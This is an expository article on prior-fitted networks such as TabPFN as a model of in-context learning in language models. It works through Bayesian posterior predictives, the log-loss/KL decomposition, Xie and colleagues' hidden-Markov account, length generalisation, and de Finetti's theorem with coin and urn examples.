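# Prior-fitted networks as a model of in-context learning in language models

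## Learning from the context: a prior-fitted network and a language model

In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a person might give a language model three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The model continues with the French for the fourth. Because the weights don't change, the three examples affect the model's output only through the input, and a new conversation starts without their effect. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first demonstration at scale, as Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich recount in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026). A network's context is everything it receives before it predicts, whether a few example pairs or a long document.

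Prior-fitted networks, or PFNs, learn in the same sense, mostly from tables. A PFN is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. Its designers train it only on synthetic datasets, which they draw from a probability distribution they choose. Because they know this distribution, the rules of probability determine the best prediction from any context, and in simple cases researchers can calculate that prediction and compare the network's output with it. This makes PFNs useful as a model of in-context learning. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a language model, because its training text comes from people who wrote for other reasons, not from a distribution that researchers chose. How far results about PFNs apply to language models depends on several differences between the two, and describing them requires some terms from Bayesian statistics.

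### A coin and two priors

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability θ, and 32 flips have given 5 heads and 27 tails. We want the probability that the next flip is heads. The value of θ is the latent task, the unobserved rule that generated the data. A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ before any flips. The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips under each candidate value of θ, which is θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the result sums to one gives the posterior, the distribution over θ given the flips. The forecast for the next flip is the average of θ over the posterior. Statisticians call this forecast the posterior predictive. In general, it is the average of each latent task's forecast, weighted by the task's probability given the context.

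The Beta family of priors keeps the arithmetic short. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. After the 32 flips the posterior is Beta(*a* + 5, *b* + 27), and the posterior predictive for heads is

(*a* + 5) / (*a* + *b* + 32).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely. It gives 6/34, or 0.176. Beta(20, 20) expresses a strong expectation that the coin is close to fair, and it gives 25/72, or 0.347. The observed frequency, which uses no prior, is 5/32, or 0.156.

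We can score such forecasts with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A confident forecast therefore has a small loss when it is right and a large loss when it is wrong. With natural logarithms, the three forecasts have the following losses on the 33rd flip.

| Forecast after 5 heads in 32 flips | Probability of heads | Log loss if heads | Log loss if tails |
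|---|---|---|---|
| Bare frequency | 5/32 = 0.156 | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 6/34 = 0.176 | 1.73 | 0.19 |
| Near-fair prior, Beta(20, 20) | 25/72 = 0.347 | 1.06 | 0.43 |

The Bayesian forecast of 0.347 has a lower expected loss than the other, 0.176, if the coin's true chance of heads is above about 0.26, and a higher one if it is below. Both forecasters reason correctly, applying the same rule to the same data, and they disagree because they started from different priors.

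We therefore can't check a Bayesian prediction until someone states the prior. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some Beta prior yields exactly that forecast after the 32 coin flips, so a single forecast from an unknown system is no evidence for or against Bayesian prediction. Forecasts over many contexts do constrain it, because the same prior has to account for all of them.

### Training a prior-fitted network

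Müller and his co-authors proposed PFNs as a cheap way to obtain posterior predictives that are otherwise slow or impossible to compute. The training procedure, as Müller, Hollmann and colleagues set it out in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), is a loop:

1. Draw a latent task from the prior.
2. Draw a dataset from that task: a set of inputs *x* with their labels *y*.
3. Choose some of the examples at random as queries and hide their labels. The rest, with labels showing, are the context *D*.
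4. Have the network output a probability distribution for each hidden label, and add up its log loss on the true ones.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower that loss, then return to step 1 with a new task.

Applied to the coin, the loop is easy to follow. A designer draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1, flips the virtual coin 33 times, gives the network 32 of the results and scores its probability for the last. Under a uniform prior every count of heads from 0 to 32 is equally common, so about one training task in 33 shows five heads. Among those tasks the hidden flip is heads 6 times in 34. The network lowers its average log loss on them by moving its forecast towards 0.176, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. A second designer who draws θ from Beta(20, 20) would push the same network towards 0.347 for the same context. (That designer's network would also get less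 practice at it. Five heads in 32 turn up in only about one task in 900 under the near-fair prior.)

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on coins of this kind under the uniform prior. They call a transformer "Bayes-filtered" if its training sequences are generated by drawing a task and then drawing data from it, so the term includes PFNs. They gave the trained network a context of 5 ones and 27 zeros, sampled many continuations and worked out which values of θ those continuations implied. The distribution of these values was close to the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

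In the general case the network's target is the posterior predictive for a label *y* at a query *x*,

p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, *t*) p(*t* | *D*) d*t*,

where *t* runs over the latent tasks. The network never produces the posterior p(*t* | *D*) that appears inside the integral. It goes from context to prediction in one pass, and the only thing the designer needs is a program that samples datasets. The older methods ask for more: Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by random steps, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it, both need formulas for the probabilities involved. Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions, are a case where the exact answer has a known formula, and Müller and colleagues used them as a test. The PFN's means and confidence bands were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its log loss came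 closer to the optimum the more synthetic datasets it had trained on.

After training, the weights do not change. A user places a labeled real dataset in the context, adds the rows whose labels are missing, and reads off the predictions. According to *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), PFNs differ from other large networks in that they train solely on artificial data and only condition on real data.

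TabPFN, the best-known PFN, does this for tables. The version in Hollmann, Müller and colleagues' *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) predicts a missing column from the others in tables of up to 10,000 rows. Its prior ranges over structural causal models, which are random graphs where each node computes a value from the nodes that feed into it and adds noise. The columns of a synthetic table are the values at randomly chosen nodes. TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while the September 2026 version, which has 220 million parameters, handles a million rows and 6,000 columns.

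TabPFN's prior is known, with two qualifications. First, its designers know the prior as a program they can sample from, but they cannot write down the posterior for a given table. The correct Bayesian answer is therefore well defined, but they cannot write it down as they can for the coin. Second, real data also influenced the choice of prior. In their 2021 experiments, Müller and colleagues used six real datasets to tune one of their priors, and Prior Labs adjusted its prior towards the wide and grouped tables on which earlier versions had done poorly. Some related systems train directly on real tables, including TabDPT and Real-TabPFN, both cited in *TabICLv2* (2026). The designers of those two systems don't know the whole prior even as a program.

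### Training a language model

A language model is trained on text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is the log loss on the actual next token, summed over all positions, and gradient descent lowers it. A PFN is trained with the same loss, but its data come from a different source. Modern language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, as Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich note. Their training text, such as web pages and novels, was not generated by first drawing a latent task.

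We can still describe text as though someone had. A document has a language, a subject, a format and an author with certain habits, and a reader who works these out from the opening pages predicts the rest better. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used this idea to explain in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022). As Aswadi and colleagues summarise their account, next-token predictions arise from a posterior over latent structure in the text, and the context updates that posterior. The French examples at the start of this section would then make one latent task, translation into French, more probable relative to the many others that could have produced a list of English words.

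If that account is right, a language model has an implicit prior, the one that would account for its predictions, whether or not anyone chose it. This prior is hard to identify. Suppose a language model is given the record of the 32 flips and assigns heads a probability of 0.25. A Beta(6, 6) prior gives exactly 11/44, or 0.25, so the model could be making perfect Bayesian predictions from a prior that moderately favours fair coins. It could equally have learned to shift observed frequencies towards one half in a way that would give quite different predictions from the Bayesian ones after 300 flips.

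Commercial models then go through post-training. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on example requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well with human raters, a second model that imitates such raters, or an automatic check such as a unit test. Because reinforcement learning aims for high scores rather than low log loss on text, a response may gain probability even if a person would rarely have written it, and the model's output probabilities need not remain forecasts. The basic PFN design has no counterpart to post-training.

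### Three differences and the systems in between

Three differences weaken the comparison between a PFN and a language model. First, a PFN's designers chose its prior, while a language model's prior is unknown. Second, the rows in a PFN's context are usually exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in every order, but the words of a sentence are not. Third, the transformer in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* has no positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in the sequence, so reordering the labelled examples does not change its prediction. Language models do use position, so reordering the examples can change their predictions.

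If a Bayesian result fails in language models, a comparison with PFNs alone makes the failure hard to explain, because any of the three differences might be responsible. Systems that share some features with each can help. Several groups have trained causal transformers on small synthetic problems. Like language models, these networks predict each element from only the earlier ones. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports one such experiment with a GPT-2-style network, where the latent task is a linear rule that relates inputs to outputs. The trained network approximates the Bayes-optimal predictor, but less closely as the inputs gain dimensions and the prior gains components. In other experiments, the latent task is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from each symbol to the next. The Prior-Fitted Language Model of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich applies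 the PFN recipe to sequences that statistically resemble text. Each training sequence comes from a new random generator, and none of the training data is natural language.

| System | Prior over latent tasks | Data in one context | Network | Exact Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Known, as a program that samples causal models | Table rows, exchangeable | Order-invariant over rows | Defined, too costly to compute |
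| Causal transformer trained on synthetic regression | Known, for instance normally distributed regression weights | Input–output pairs, exchangeable | Reads positions | Computable |
| Causal transformer trained on synthetic Markov chains | Known, for instance uniform over each symbol's transition probabilities | Ordered: each symbol depends on the one before | Reads positions | Computable |
| Prior-Fitted Language Model | Known, as a program that samples recurrent causal models | Ordered byte sequences with long-range dependence | Causal, sensitive to order | Defined, too costly to compute |
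| Commercial language model | Unknown | Ordered text | Reads positions | No stated prior to compute it from |

The entry for TabPFN describes the basic design. The newest prior from Prior Labs also generates grouped tables. In these tables, the rows to predict come from a different group than the labelled rows, so the two are not interchangeable.

Adjacent rows of the table differ in fewer respects than the first and the last. TabPFN and the regression transformer both have a known prior and exchangeable data, so if the regression transformer departs from the Bayesian answer in a way that depends on the order of the examples, the network is probably the cause. With Markov chains, the order of the data carries information, but the prior is still known and the exact answer can still be computed. The Prior-Fitted Language Model uses sequences long and intricate enough that real text can serve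 as a test, but the exact answer is no longer available. Only in the last row is the prior unknown. These comparisons don't fully isolate each change, since the systems also differ in size, training time and the number of distinct tasks they trained on, but in the synthetic cases an experimenter can vary any of these while holding the rest fixed.

That last step also introduces both post-training, which none of the four systems above it undergoes, and a finite corpus. A PFN's sampling program can generate new data indefinitely, and in the experiments of Aswadi and colleagues every training step draws fresh sequences, so none repeats. A text corpus is large but limited, and popular passages occur in it many times. This matters for measuring in-context learning. Müller, Reuter and colleagues count it among the advantages of PFNs that purely synthetic training rules out leakage, the presence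 of test data in the training set. A language model may well have seen the test data before. If it correctly fills in the missing column of a famous dataset, the rows in its prompt may have contributed little to the answer.

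## What training on log loss guarantees, and for which data

PFNs and language models train on the same loss, and a short calculation gives the best possible predictor for both. Write *c* for a context, *y* for the item that follows it, p for the probability law that produced the training data, and q for the network's predictions. The expected training loss is the average of −log q(*y* | *c*) over contexts and next items from p. Adding and subtracting log p(*y* | *c*) inside the average splits it in two:

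E[−log q(*y* | *c*)] = E[−log p(*y* | *c*)] + E[log p(*y* | *c*) − log q(*y* | *c*)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next item given its context. It does not depend on the network, and even a forecaster who knew p would incur this loss. The second term is the expected KL divergence between p(· | *c*) and q(· | *c*), which is the extra loss from predicting with q when p is true. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's prediction equals the true conditional distribution in every context that can occur.

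In the coin example, with 5 heads in 32 flips and a uniform prior, the true conditional probability of heads is 0.176. The entropy of the next flip is 0.672 bits, which is also the expected loss of a network that outputs 0.176. A network that outputs 0.347, the correct answer under the near-fair prior, has an expected loss of 0.776 bits. The difference of 0.104 bits is the KL divergence.

Müller and colleagues proved this for PFNs in 2021. A PFN's training loss equals the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive, plus a constant, so the network with the lowest loss matches the posterior predictive exactly if some setting of its weights can represent it. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) point out in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that the proof doesn't require the input to be a table. A similar identity holds for squared error. *In-Context Learning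 Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits an in-context learner's error into its distance from the Bayesian predictor and the variance of the posterior. No learner can remove the posterior variance, but it shrinks as the context grows.

For text, p is the process that produced the documents, and the best language model gives each token its conditional probability under that process. Text poses two problems that the coin doesn't. First, nobody knows its entropy, so nobody can tell how much of a language model's loss is KL divergence. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that the loss is only an upper bound on that divergence, because the divergence depends on an unknown density. Second, the corpus is finite and most long passages occur in it once, so a predictor that minimised the loss on the corpus itself would continue each of them word for word. If p means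 the wider source that the corpus samples, a model's closeness to p depends on how the network generalises, which the decomposition doesn't address.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The term "Bayesian in-context learning" covers two claims. The weak claim is that a language model approximates the conditional distributions of its training text. The strong claim is that a specific latent task, with a stable prior and likelihood, explains the model's behaviour. The decomposition supports the weak claim, given enough data, a large enough network and successful optimisation, but it doesn't support the strong claim because it contains no latent task or prior.

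In a PFN the two claims are easy to confuse, because the designer drew a latent task before drawing the data, so the conditional distribution of the training data is the posterior predictive. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) write that a model with unlimited data and compute "is a Bayesian predictor: it learns the pretraining distribution". That is correct for their experiments, where each training sequence comes from a function they sampled from known families. In their workshop abstract, *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference*, they report evidence that high-capacity transformers imitate the Bayesian predictor in cases where they could compute it. For text, a model can learn the pretraining distribution without that settling whether it is a Bayesian predictor in the strong sense.

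The weak claim alone explains why predictions improve as a context gets longer. Under the uniform prior, the best possible forecaster has an expected loss of 1 bit on the first flip, 0.918 bits on the second and 0.874 on the third, and the loss continues to fall towards 0.721. Any network that matches the conditionals will show the same decline. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that models trained on next-token prediction must adapt to their context, especially if the source is non-ergodic, meaning that each sequence follows one of several regimes throughout, as each sequence of flips uses a single coin. Their argument covers only contexts from the training distribution.

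Pólya's urn shows the difference between the two claims. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. After 5 red and 27 black draws, the urn holds 6 red balls and 28 black ones, so the next draw is red with probability 6/34. If red corresponds to heads, the forecast is the same for a coin whose probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior, and this is true after every history. In the urn, the sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. For the coin, the probability of heads, heads, tails is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over the uniform prior, which is also 1/12. In general, a sequence with *h* reds and *t* blacks, or *h* heads and *t* tails, has probability *h*! *t*! / (*h* + *t* + 1)!.

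A program that simulates the urn stores two ball counts and updates them after each draw, without fixing a bias in advance. A program that simulates the coin picks a bias θ once and keeps it. Their outputs have exactly the same distribution, so training on either gives the same expected loss and the same best predictor. The loss therefore can't establish that a latent bias exists. One can still introduce a bias for the urn afterwards, as the long-run fraction of red balls. The next section covers de Finetti's theorem, which gives the conditions under which such a construction is possible.

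A latent task can also be underdetermined when everyone agrees that there is one. Suppose that all training sequences are three flips long. For each possible sequence, a uniform prior on θ gives the same probability as a prior that puts half its weight on 0.211 and half on 0.789. But four heads in a row have probability 0.200 under the uniform prior and 0.194 under the other. In a regression example from Aswadi and colleagues, two priors lead, after one observation, to posteriors with the same mean but different shapes, so someone who compared only point predictions could not tell them apart.

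If the strong claim held for a language model, a researcher could estimate the model's prior from one set of contexts and use it to predict the model's behaviour in others, including contexts that rarely occur in text. The weak claim gives no reason to expect those predictions to be accurate.

### Errors on rare contexts

The KL term in the decomposition is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in training. Suppose a network gives a probability of 1/32 to a continuation that is certain, an error of 5 bits, and does this on a class of contexts with a total probability of one in a million. The error adds 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 bits to the expected loss, which is too small to appear in losses reported to the common two or three decimal places.

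A low average error limits how often large errors occur in training data. If a network's expected KL divergence is 0.01 bits, the divergence can reach 5 bits or more on at most one context in 500, because more such contexts would push the average above 0.01. A user's contexts may still all fall within that one in 500.

In a small experiment on reasoning about graphs, Chen, Huang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence, which is an average over responses, and what they call the coverage profile. The coverage profile is the share of responses from the true distribution whose probability the model understates by a factor of *N* or more. During training, the KL divergence fell steadily, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large *N*, the coverage profile better predicted whether at least one of *N* sampled responses would be correct.

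Few-shot prompts, which string together several worked examples of one task, are rare in ordinary text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn to use such prompts from parallel structures in ordinary text. These are pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within one context window, such as two mentions of infant mortality in a medical abstract, each ending in a year. To detect a pair, they trained a language model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much its prediction of the later one improved. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random token, continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text, and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as converting verbs between tenses. In-context accuracy fell by 51% relative to models trained on clean text.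 Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by 2%.

The 51% figure probably overstates the effect of simply leaving parallel structures out, because random replacements also make a model unlearn a pattern it had already learned, as the researchers acknowledge. But the experiment still suggests that accuracy on few-shot prompts comes largely from training on other contexts that resemble them. The loss rewards good predictions on parallel structures, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will apply what it learned from them to a list of verbs and their past tenses.

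A PFN's training guarantee doesn't cover the contexts its users care about. The expected KL divergence is an average over tables generated from random causal graphs in TabPFN's training program, and a hospital's patient table wasn't generated that way. TabPFN predicts well on real tables, but this is an empirical finding about those tables, and no theorem about its loss implies it.

### Xie and colleagues' account of prompts

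Xie and colleagues, who gave the first full statement of the strong claim for language models, address this mismatch between prompts and training text. They assume that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves from one unobserved state to the next with fixed probabilities and emits a token from each state. Generating a document starts with drawing a latent task, which they call a concept, and the concept sets the transition probabilities for the whole document. In their running example, one concept corresponds to short biographies, which typically move from a name to a nationality to an occupation.

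A prompt in this setting consists of *n* examples from one concept, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break. Each example has *k* tokens, and the last token is the label. Because each example starts afresh, the prompt contains transitions that are rare in documents. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would go on to physics, while the prompt goes on to Mahatma Gandhi. The whole prompt is therefore very improbable under the training distribution, even if each example looks normal.

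Xie and colleagues then assume that the language model has fitted the training distribution perfectly. That leaves a question about probability alone: does the exact posterior, calculated from the training distribution, find the right concept from such an odd sequence? Each example supplies evidence for the prompt's concept *t*\* over a rival *t*, and each break between examples can supply misleading evidence. The right concept wins if the evidence within an example is larger than the worst possible damage at the breaks. This is their distinguishability condition:

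KL₁(*t*\* ‖ *t*) + KL₂(*t*\* ‖ *t*) + … + KLₖ(*t*\* ‖ *t*) > ε_start + ε_delim, for every rival *t*.

KLⱼ is the expected KL divergence between the prompt's distribution for the *j*-th token of an example and the prediction under the rival concept. The error ε_start is large if some starting states are very rare in training documents, and ε_delim is large if the concepts differ in how likely they are to produce a delimiter.

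The condition holds, for example, if each example contributes 3 bits of evidence against a rival concept and each break removes at most 2. The right concept then gains at least 1 bit per example, so the odds in its favour at least double each time and grow by a factor of at least a million after 20 examples. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the most probable label under the training distribution becomes the most probable label under the prompt's own distribution. If some rival is too similar to satisfy the condition, an error may remain, but under further assumptions the bound on that error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the length of each example.

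The theorem has a narrower scope than the phrase "implicit Bayesian inference" suggests. It covers only the top label, not the probabilities, and it requires the prompt's concept to be among those in the training data. It also concerns the exact training distribution, and assumes that a trained network follows that distribution even on sequences as improbable as prompts, where the loss gives little assurance that it does.

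Xie and colleagues tested the assumption with GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally likely concepts. The hidden state at each step pairs one of ten entities, which rarely changes, with one of ten properties, which changes often. A fixed table gives the token for each pair, and the concept determines how likely each property is to follow another. The team trained GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and then gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

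Three experiments with a four-layer transformer show how much in-context learning depends on the training data. When the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the documents contained every possible transition at random, so varied transitions aren't enough. And when the prompts came from five new concepts, the network did not learn them from the examples. The theorem doesn't cover this last case, because it assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in training. The failure is consistent with a network whose implicit prior covers little beyond the five training concepts, but many other learning methods would probably also fail after training on so few concepts.

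The results also directly illustrate how little we can learn from the average loss. The figures below are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
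| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues point to the two larger transformers, which have the same loss but different accuracies. The intervals for those accuracies overlap widely, so the comparison is weak. The LSTM provides a stronger comparison, because its loss is slightly higher than the 16-layer transformer's but its accuracy on prompts is 11 points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's structure resembles that of a hidden Markov model. If so, the network's design determined how well it handled contexts to which the loss gave almost no weight.

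GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed the four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few, perhaps because the first breaks between examples mislead the network before the evidence accumulates.

### Contexts longer than those in training

The theorem of Xie and colleagues concerns the limit of infinitely many examples, but every real network trains on contexts of limited length. The first TabPFN trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, but its predictions kept improving on larger ones. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) examines why. The log-loss guarantee does not cover table sizes that never occur in training, and Nagler sees no reason to believe that a PFN acts like the posterior predictive of any prior at those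 sizes.

He therefore treats the trained network as an ordinary statistical formula that turns *n* rows into a prediction. Its error has two parts, variance and bias. Variance is how much its predictions scatter across different samples of *n* rows from the same source. Bias is the distance between the average of those predictions and the truth.

For the variance to vanish, each row must lose influence fast enough as the table grows. Swapping one row in a table of *n* rows may change the prediction by at most *L* / *n*^α, for some constant *L* and some α greater than 1/2. Nagler proves that for a one-layer transformer, the scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, whatever the trained weights. This is because attention takes a weighted average of the rows with weights that sum to one, so each row's share must be tiny in a table of 10,000 rows.

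Bias is harder to remove. Nagler shows that a predictor whose bias vanishes for a wide range of data sources must be local, meaning that in a very large table only the rows close to the query can affect the prediction. Standard attention isn't local, because it gives every row some weight, however dissimilar. So the bias may fall as the table grows within the range of sizes the network trained on, but there is no general reason for it to keep falling beyond that range.

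Nagler tested this on the first version of TabPFN, using 500 simulated datasets with five features and two classes. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*n*, and the squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off. When he gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, though the variance was slightly higher. The 1,000-row figure is specific to that version.

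This result weakens a common argument for the strong claim. A Bayesian learner would improve with more examples, but so does a fixed formula that averages its inputs, even at dataset sizes where the network has no posterior predictive to approximate. Nagler's theorems assume independent rows and a network that ignores their order, so they don't apply directly to a language model that reads a long prompt.

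### When the exact posterior is available

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter examined how well the exact posterior predicts a network's behaviour on data the training program would never generate. They chose priors with a large but finite set of functions, so that a computer can evaluate the posterior predictive as a weighted sum. They trained small PFNs on contexts of up to 100 noisy points and plotted the networks' predictions next to the exact ones.

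The posterior explains several of the network's surprising predictions. A PFN trained only on step functions, each with one abrupt jump, predicted a smooth curve through points on a straight line, because many different steps are compatible with such points and their average is smooth. Another PFN, trained on sine waves of a single frequency, predicted a nearly flat line when given points from a wave of a different frequency. The posterior was spread over waves with many different offsets, which cancel out when averaged. A third, trained on sine waves and on sloped straight lines, could fit a sine wave with a slight slope, although its training data contained no such functions. Earlier work by Yadlowsky and colleagues had suggested that transformers could not combine function classes in this way.

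Two of the limits they report come from Bayesian prediction itself, so a perfect network would have them too. A mixture of functions may fit the data well and still receive little weight. For example, averaging a step up and a step down can produce a bump, but each step alone fits part of the data very badly, so the posterior gives both a low probability. More data doesn't help, because each step then gets more points wrong.

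The other limit is misspecification, where no function in the prior matches the source. In one example, the prior allows only two coins, with a probability of heads of 0.3 or 0.6, but the data are flips of a fair coin. Before any flips the forecast is 0.45. After 5 heads in 10 flips it is 0.498, almost exactly right. After 50 heads in 100 flips it is 0.600, because the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin have grown to about 800 to 1. Nagler proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior predictive converges to the distribution in the prior's range with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. That distribution may be very close to the truth if the prior is broad, but with only two coins it isn't, and the extra data make the forecast worse and more confident.

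The remaining limits come from the network. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter gradually moved the points in a context into arrangements that were less likely under the prior. The PFN followed the exact posterior at first, but then switched to something like copying the label of the nearest point, although the posterior was still well defined. This is expected, because the guarantee weights errors by how often their contexts occur. Beyond the support of the training data, where contexts have probability zero, there is no right answer to approximate. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter also trained 100 small networks, identical except for their random seeds, to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. The networks disagreed on inputs in between.

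One failure occurred on ordinary, probable data. The PFN has no positional encodings, and an attention average over identical items is the same however many there are. After training on coins, it gave the same forecast after one head as after many heads in a row, while the exact forecast moves towards certainty. The same problem arises whenever records of different lengths have the same proportion of heads, as with the coin from the beginning of this article. Under the uniform prior, 5 heads in 32 flips should give 0.176 and 10 heads in 64 should give 0.167, but a network that uses only the proportion of heads gives both records the same forecast. More training doesn't solve this, because no setting of the weights represents the posterior predictive. The 2021 theorem requires that one does.

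Departing from the posterior can also improve a prediction. On data from a sloped sine wave, the exact posterior under the prior of waves and lines fits well at first but gets worse as points are added, for the same reason as in the example with two coins. The PFN instead continued to predict a sloped sine wave, which was closer to the source of the data than the posterior's prediction.

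## Exchangeable data and ordered text

We can describe draws from Pólya's urn as flips of a coin with a random bias because the order of the draws doesn't affect their joint probability. This property is called exchangeability. Formally, a sequence of random variables is exchangeable if, for every *n*, no reordering of the first *n* variables changes their joint distribution.

The coin with a uniform prior meets this definition. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and the sequence 0, 1, 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2. The individual forecasts differ, but both products equal 1/12.

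Exchangeable flips need not be independent. Before any flips, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2, but it rises to 2/3 if the first lands heads, because the first flip is evidence about the coin's bias. Likewise, the fifth card from a shuffled deck is as likely to be an ace as the first, but seeing the first card changes the odds for the fifth.

### De Finetti's theorem

If someone draws a bias from a prior and then flips the coin independently, the data are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends only on its numbers of heads and tails. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. For any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a prior Π on θ such that every finite sequence with *h* ones and *t* zeros has probability

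∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dΠ(θ).

The theorem also covers richer items, such as table rows. The latent quantity is then a whole probability distribution over rows, and the rows are independent draws from it.

The infinite sequence determines the latent distribution. For 0s and 1s, θ is the long-run fraction of ones, and for rows it is the long-run frequency of each kind of row. The prior is therefore unique. Two different priors may assign the same probability to every sequence of three flips, as in the previous section, but they must assign different probabilities to some longer finite sequence.

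This gives a PFN's latent task a definite meaning, although a narrower one than its designer might expect. TabPFN's training program draws a causal graph and then generates rows from it, but some pairs of graphs generate exactly the same distribution over rows. For example, if two columns are normally distributed and linearly related, a graph in which the first causes the second can produce the same distribution over rows as one in which the second causes the first, so we can't tell the two graphs apart from any number of rows. The rows do determine the distribution they come from, which is all that the posterior predictive depends on.

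The theorem assumes an infinite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Red–black and black–red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. Red–red is impossible, but a mixture of independent draws gives it probability zero only if θ is always zero, and then no red ball could appear. The mismatch shrinks as the urn grows. The first two balls from an urn with 50 of each colour are both red with probability 0.247, close to the 0.25 for independent draws.

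De Finetti's theorem also connects the weak and strong claims about Bayesian in-context learning. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out that if a model's own predictions define an exchangeable sequence of examples, they must have the form of a posterior predictive for some prior. The strong claim then follows without inspecting the network, though the prior might be odd. If the predictions aren't exchangeable, no model that draws examples independently from a latent distribution can match them exactly.

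### Markov exchangeability

Many ordered sequences have a weaker symmetry. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the order affects the probability only through the transitions. For example, a chain on the symbols A and B might start at A, with uniform priors on the chance of leaving A and the chance of leaving B. The sequences AABA and ABAA both contain one transition from A to A, one from A to B and one from B to A. The two transitions out of A have a combined probability of 1/6 and the transition out of B has a probability of 1/2, so each sequence has probability 1/12. AABB and ABAB each contain two As and two Bs, but their transitions differ, and their probabilities are 1/12 and 1/6.

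*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if any two sequences with the same first state and the same transition counts have the same probability. This property is now often called Markov exchangeability. Aswadi and colleagues state the recurrence condition as the sequence returning to every state infinitely often with probability one. In such a mixture, the latent task is a table of transition probabilities, and the entry for moving from state A to state B is the long-run share of visits to A that lead to B.

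A small example shows why the theorem needs recurrence. A process that always produces AAABBBB…, with three As and then Bs forever, is Markov-exchangeable, because no other sequence starting at A has the same transition counts. But it isn't a mixture of Markov chains. A chain that can leave A has some chance of leaving after the first A, and this process never does. Because the As never come back, we can't recover the transition probabilities out of A from long-run frequencies.

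Real contexts are finite, so infinite sequences are an idealisation here too. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) shows that if *n* symbols are Markov-exchangeable and stationary (their statistics are the same at every position), then any stretch of *k* < *n* consecutive symbols is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

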